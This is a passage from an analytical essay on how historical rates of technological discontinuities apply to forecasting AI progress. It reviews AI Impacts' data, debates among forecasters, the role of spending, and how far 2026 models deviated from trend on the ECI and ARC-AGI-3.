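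Earlier work also found progress concentrated in short periods. M'Hamdi and Jeong report that Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets in 2005 and found that performance followed paths that resembled steps, improving little for a time and then rising, rather than a single S-curve.

A technology can improve in steps without any discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense. Suppose a component improves by 26% once every ten years and not at all in between. Every episode lasts one year, and the first gain makes up all the improvement in each three-year period. But each step only brings the component back up to its average trend, so the step's size is zero years.

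The size in years also depends on the previous rate of improvement, which is not part of the 1.26-fold threshold. Suppose an advance just passes the threshold, one year after the previous record. If the capability had been improving by 10% a year, the advance is a jump of 1.4 years. At 5% a year, it is a jump of 3.7 years. It reaches ten years only if the previous rate was about 2% a year or less, and a hundred years only if the rate was below about 0.23%.

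The share of single-year episodes describes how long bursts of improvement last. It does not measure how far each burst exceeded the earlier trend, so it cannot be compared with the 32% of trends in AI Impacts' collection.

Researchers could calculate how often jumps occur from the same catalogues by applying AI Impacts' formula to all 204 frontiers. M'Hamdi and Jeong selected these capabilities mainly by fixed rules, such as requiring at least 1,000 product records and a total change of about 41%, and then checked that each measurement made sense. The rule about total change excludes components that barely improved, but the rest were not chosen for being known to jump. The sample would be closer to the random one that Grace asked for, although it covers only electronics and only about two decades. With so short a history, few capabilities would have a well-established trend before a jump,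 and even fewer would provide convincing evidence that an advance came a hundred years early.

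## Using past jumps to estimate the chance of future ones

AI Impacts collected its historical cases to help forecast AI. Anyone who uses them that way relies on four premises:

1. Past technologies jumped with a certain frequency.
2. The new technology belongs to the same reference class as the past ones.
3. The metrics that jumped resemble the metrics that matter for the new technology.
4. The conditions behind the past frequency still hold.

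If all four premises hold, the past frequency is a fair starting estimate, which the forecaster can then adjust for whatever is special about the new case. If any of them fails, the forecaster has to rely more on knowledge of the technology itself. A failed premise is not in itself a reason to expect fewer jumps, since AI could differ from ships and bridges in ways that make jumps more common.

### Choosing a starting estimate

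On a page about artificial general intelligence that was online by March 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". It had seen no convincing argument that one was much more likely in AI, but it considered the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed. At that point it had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 it had found 88, and Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought.

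In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere first estimated that about 10% of technologies have a large robust jump at some point, and that for those technologies the chance of a jump is about 1% a year. For AI he raised the two figures to about 30% and 2%. The only reason he gave for raising them was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. He said he drew on his forecasting experience rather than a principled method, and that more thought might change the result substantially.

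Sempere's two original figures together give about a 1% chance that a technology will jump in the next ten years. The adjusted figures for AI give about 5.5%. His judgement about AI therefore changed the forecast far more than most refinements of the historical frequency would.

In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a transcript of a discussion among people in AI safety, the researcher Rohin Shah started with about a 5% chance of a jump around the time AI reaches roughly human-level intelligence. Sempere objected that his own base rate was much higher, since he had rated 24% of his 50 technologies as having a big discontinuity. Shah replied that 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a field's history, but they were discussing a jump at one particular point. If a 24% chance is spread evenly over five stages of a field's history, each stage gets about 5%.

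Shah gave three more reasons for a low figure. First, people had worked on AI for 60 years, so they had probably already made the easy discoveries. Second, nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump, whereas he thought people could have foreseen the jumps from nuclear weapons and spaceflight. He acknowledged that this might be hindsight. Third, the jump under discussion was far bigger than most of Sempere's, more as if the first bomb to destroy a city had also destroyed the Earth. Based on all these reasons, he put the chance well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that the whole approach was wrong.

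Shah also went through Sempere's 12 big discontinuities one by one, while admitting that he knew very little about most of the technologies. Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, credits the Wright brothers with the discontinuity in aviation and describes them as more analytical than the reckless pioneers before them. Shah set this case aside because he saw the first flight as the start of a new technology that few people were working on and that at first had little effect on anything people cared about. He also set aside the growth in petroleum use, because nobody had been trying to maximise how much people burned.

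Sempere also doubted that the transistor was a discontinuity. The type he had in mind, the MOSFET, was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor. Figures from the economist William Nordhaus support his doubt, since computations per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

Shah and Sempere disagreed much more about how to use the historical record than about the record itself. Shah accepted nuclear weapons, spaceflight and printing as discontinuities, and thought that aluminium and rockets probably were too. That is about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, the same figure Sempere reached after allowing for AI Impacts' stricter standard.

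### Whether AI belongs with past technologies

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who have debated the speed of AI progress, disagree about whether past technologies are a fair comparison for AI.

Christiano bases his forecast for AI on two regularities he sees in the history of technology. Achieving anything useful generally takes a lot of work, and the more valuable a result would be, the more people work towards it. He is slightly less sure of the second. If both hold, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse version of any important invention before it arrives. The Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone because few others were trying, since aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they mattered. Machine learning is a large industry, and Christiano expects small ideas to have big effects there only rarely. He therefore expects the world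 to see very powerful AI some years before incredibly powerful AI.

Yudkowsky agrees that most things take a lot of work, but thinks Christiano needs further premises to conclude that progress will be gradual. If the decisive AI system costs $100 billion, for example, several groups must first spend $10 billion each, and that smaller sum must already buy much of the benefit. Yudkowsky does not think history guarantees either. He argues that core research often gains little from having more than about 50 people, and that some inventions have no predecessors that could do much of the same work.

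Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, attacked the comparison more directly. He argued that someone who knows engineers are building something like a new human should pay little attention to how rarely technologies like steam engines or telescopes transformed the world, just as a customer already in a bookshop has no reason to worry that most shops don't sell books. General intelligence has already transformed the world once, in humans. How much the first machines with it can do depends on how intelligence physically works, not on what people find important. Yudkowsky endorsed this argument.

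Shah answered that if inventions in many unrelated fields rarely have a large immediate impact, there is probably some common reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He would therefore start from the historical frequency and depart from it only if he learned something specific. For a new bomb, "it uses entirely new physics" would be a good reason to do so. He saw no comparable reason in AI, because he did not see why a human brain should be different in kind from an artificial neural network. His impression was that Yudkowsky did think general intelligence was different in kind, and he considered this the crux of the disagreement.

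If so, more data on ships and bridges would not settle it. A forecaster who is unsure can combine the two views. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that general intelligence is different in kind, with a 50% chance of a jump if it is and 5% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is 14%, and only four percentage points of that come from the historical frequency. Doubling the 5% would raise the total to 18%, while doubling the 20% would raise it to 23%.

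The usual evidence that intelligence is special comes from human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than chimpanzees in some ways, though the two diverged recently in evolutionary terms. AI Impacts replied that evolution was selecting for survival and success in a social group, not for the things humans excel at, such as science, and that humans may not have improved so abruptly in the traits under selection. Much of the human advantage may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than from better individual brains. On this account, the jump in human success resembles the Paris Gun's jump in the altitude record, which was abrupt partly because nobody had been trying to raise the record.

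A more recent argument for setting AI apart is that AI systems may improve themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within the next two to ten years. The group expects the resulting models to be so capable that current arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter.

AI Impacts had considered such a loop on its page about AGI. It pointed out that feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough and long enough to dominate everything else. It also noted that self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. A count of past jumps is therefore of limited use for assessing self-improvement, since it doesn't measure how often growth rates have changed or how far they rose.

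### Replies that assumed jumps were rare

AI Impacts replies in the same way to several other arguments that some feature of AI might cause a jump. It says that many technologies share the feature, so we would see jumps often if the feature caused them.

One such feature is that a developer who has trained one advanced system can run a huge number of copies of it. But all software can be copied this way, as AI Impacts pointed out, and copies of a new audio player just replace copies of a slightly worse one. Copying could amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could start one.

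Another argument for expecting a jump is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever found it would make most of the progress at once. AI Impacts replied that people have discovered many simple things, but jumps have still been rare. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence proved unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if simple inventions did tend to cause jumps that its search had missed.

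Of AI Impacts' replies, the one about uneven skills has aged worst. A self-driving car cannot replace a human driver until it is good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at one part, such as noticing bicycles. When such cars become common, the safety of cyclists might jump. AI Impacts answered that machines and methods replace one another all the time, so if large jumps are rare, this mechanism cannot often cause them. It said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern of such jumps elsewhere.

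Its own fuller collection has only ten large robust events, and two of them are good candidates for this mechanism. The first non-stop transatlantic flight and the R-7 missile both needed enough range before their speed could count. These cases weaken the claim that the mechanism rarely produces jumps, though they do not show that it usually does.

A second part of the reply still stands, which is that people can often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not cause a jump in navigation. Using a machine's strengths this way works less well for speed, because a person cannot steer safely at the pace of a computer.

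### Whether the counted metrics are the ones that matter

Most of the jumps that AI Impacts found were in features of products, such as the size of a ship. Forecasters care more about AI's economic value, or whether it gives one group power over others. Small technical improvements could cause a large change in either. For example, boats that improve gradually might suddenly be able to reach the next island.

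AI Impacts gave a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that reached 500 would be a hundred times as useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make one. Bullet speed would then jump, but the gun would also cost far more, so buyers would get little more value for money. If markets usually work this way, the frequency of jumps in product features overestimates the frequency of jumps in economic value.

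The argument works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance and can reach it by spending more. It also concerns the gun's value relative to its price, but the first 500-metre gun would be just as dangerous to an opposing army if it were expensive.

AI Impacts also considered whether overtaking humans might be a threshold of its own. It did not think so, because people differ widely in skill and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. Employers can also use a mix of people and machines.

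A further difficulty is that a new technology can start high on a wholly new metric. The record for the width of flying machines, for example, started at 40 feet with the first aeroplane. AGI might likewise start high on something important. AI Impacts replied that people would almost certainly have pursued the same goal before by other means, so a broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. Broad measures are therefore a useful check on claims that a new AI system can do something unprecedented.

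Two commenters on Sempere's estimate, who appear to be Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, disagreed about how many metrics to consider. Shah argued that GPT-3 was a central example of continuous progress because it followed an established trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kokotajlo replied that no single metric is enough to settle the question. A model could follow the trend in perplexity and still be a jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and he would count a jump in any strategically important ability as a discontinuity. He agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a jump in any of them.

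Kokotajlo's standard can greatly change the starting estimate. Suppose that 30 abilities are strategically important and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of a large jump, the average rate in AI Impacts' collection. A single ability then has a 1% chance of jumping within ten years. If the abilities are independent, the chance that at least one jumps in that time is 26%.

The abilities on the list are not independent, because a better language model usually improves at many things together, so the true figure would be lower than 26%. But the number of abilities on the list matters at least as much as the historical rate, and it can't be found by counting past cases. Forecasters would also have to write the list before seeing the results, because otherwise someone could keep adding abilities until one of them jumped.

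### Whether to count jumps that money bought

Shah and Kokotajlo also disagreed about spending. Shah argued that OpenAI had made GPT-3 by putting more resources into a method whose results it could already predict. Any jump was in spending, which a forecaster can model separately.

One defence of Sempere's view was that OpenAI had spent more than other groups and built a much larger model than theirs, sooner than expected. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The previous record holder, Microsoft's Turing NLG, had 17 billion and was about four months older. OpenAI's GPT-2 had set the record a year before Turing NLG with 1.5 billion. At the pace of growth between those two models, the increase to GPT-3 should have taken about eleven and a half months instead of four, so by AI Impacts' formula GPT-3 was seven or eight months early. This comparison is of model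 size, which depends largely on spending. There was no comparable jump in how well models predicted text.

Kokotajlo answered that several of the jumps in AI Impacts' collection had also come from sudden spending. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, since the Manhattan Project presumably spent far more than earlier research on explosives. The formula includes jumps regardless of cause, so these count toward the historical frequency. A forecaster who excludes spending from the forecast for AI must therefore also exclude the jumps it caused from the historical count, which lowers the starting estimate.

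Shah accepted that spending had caused some past jumps. He took this as a further reason to expect fewer in AI, because he was fairly confident that spending on AI would not jump soon. Kokotajlo was less sure. He thought a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra had largely assumed steady spending, and he did not remember her checking whether any government might be running a secret project.

Shah then estimated how large a jump a secret project could cause. An American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had started five years earlier and would finish the next day would cost about $1 trillion. The leading AI projects of the time cost about $100 million, so the secret one would be 10,000 times as large. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every 3.4 months. A 10,000-fold increase is 13.3 doublings, which would put the secret project a little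 less than four years ahead of the trend.

The calculation assumes that computing power has a constant price and that nothing else improves. The result would also be smaller today if leading projects have become more expensive. Against a rival project costing $1 billion, the same $1 trillion would buy only a thousandfold lead, or less than three years of progress at the same pace. As developers openly spend more, there is less room for a surprise, and this changes the conditions that produced the historical frequency.

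The chance may change in the opposite direction if AI takes over AI research. Sempere noted that one could argue his probabilities would apply only while humans did the research. Every event in his list and AI Impacts' came from human engineers, so neither list includes a technology that designed its successor.

### AlexNet, chess and the ten-year threshold

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump of ten years in either. One was image recognition. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won a yearly competition called ImageNet by labelling far more pictures correctly than earlier entrants had. AI Impacts compared it with the results of the previous two years on three versions of the metric (the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse), and AlexNet was less than ten years ahead on all of them. The trend included only two earlier competitions, which was too few for a forecaster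 to rely on it much.

The chess data are much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by their results against one another, and AI Impacts tracked the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump was equal to four years of progress, in 2008, according to Grace, or slightly over five, in 2007, according to the older page on AGI.

Grace notes that two trends are not very many. AI Impacts also had not checked whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games with one method, was a jump in the number of games a single system could play well. AI Impacts said that one substantial jump on a metric people had been trying to improve would make it expect more jumps near AGI. This was partly because so many people expected such jumps, and a real case would suggest that they had understood something missing from AI Impacts' own list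 of arguments.

However, ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 41 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If a single model had made that entire gain at once, it would have been less than three years ahead of the recent trend of 14 or 15 points a year.

The threshold is even less useful for the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles 30 times in ten years and grows about a billionfold. To meet the threshold, a system that could do one-hour tasks would have to jump to tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years.

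A large jump, of 100 years, would require a gain of some 1,400 points on the index, or multiplying task length by a 91-digit number. That is not a serious possibility on these measures, so Sempere's 30% estimate for a "large and robust" discontinuity in AI makes sense only with a looser standard or a slower-moving metric. The same applies to AI Impacts' low estimate. Finding that AI is unlikely to jump ahead by ten years of progress at its current pace would do little to reassure someone who needs two years to prepare.

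A forecaster who lowers the threshold for AI needs a new count of past cases, perhaps of technologies that also doubled every few months. A threshold of one year of progress, for example, would currently be 14 or 15 points on the index or an eightfold increase in task length. The historical frequency does not apply to that threshold. In a field that improves by 1% a year, one year ahead of trend is a gain of only about 1%, which nobody would record as a discontinuity.

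Another option is to define the jump by its effects, such as world output doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four. If growth accelerated gradually, the four-year doubling would come first, so skipping it would mean an abrupt change, however fast AI had been improving. Shah thought such a jump more likely than a sudden leap from today's world to catastrophe. The weakness of this definition is that output figures would confirm the jump only after much of it had happened.

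### Two measures of AI progress in 2026

Results from 2026 show how much the choice of metric matters. In March the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can cope with unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives the highest score by a leading model as 0.50%. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model, using the foundation's standard setup for comparing models.

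The ECI barely departed from its trend. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported a rise from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15, so GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks ahead of the trend.

Even on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra was not much of a jump by this measure. Its score of 62.7% came three to four months earlier than a straight line through the March and July scores would predict, but two or three weeks later than an exponential through them would predict. The size of the jump was also limited because scores cannot exceed 100%. A perfect score on 3 September would have been less than ten months ahead of the straight line.

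The formula cannot measure the more dramatic step, from 0.50% to 30.16%, because the test had no earlier trend. Calling that step a discontinuity requires treating the near-zero scores in March as evidence of slow progress before the test existed. But those scores may be low because test designers often look for tasks that current AI fails at. Scores on a new test therefore tend to start near zero and then rise quickly if AI improves at all. Developers can also start working on the weakness once the test exposes it.

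GPT-6 Astra arrived within about a week of the date that the two earlier scores imply when scores are measured by the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which allows for the limits at 0% and 100%. Two scores are far too few to establish the trend, but they show that a rise from 30% to 63% in six weeks can be a continuation of earlier progress.

The setup also affects the result. On the same day, the foundation measured 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a different setup, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information in the model's context. A graph that joined Claude Opus 5's score to the 99.9% would show a rise more than twice as large as the like-for-like comparison does.

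The ECI can rise smoothly even when an important ability jumps, because it combines many benchmarks and a sudden gain in one ability has little effect if the others improve as usual. By Kokotajlo's standard, a jump in the ability to learn unfamiliar environments would count if that ability were strategically important, even if the index showed no jump. A forecaster who cares about overall ability has good reason to prefer the index, and would have found nothing unusual in 2026 that called for a higher base rate.
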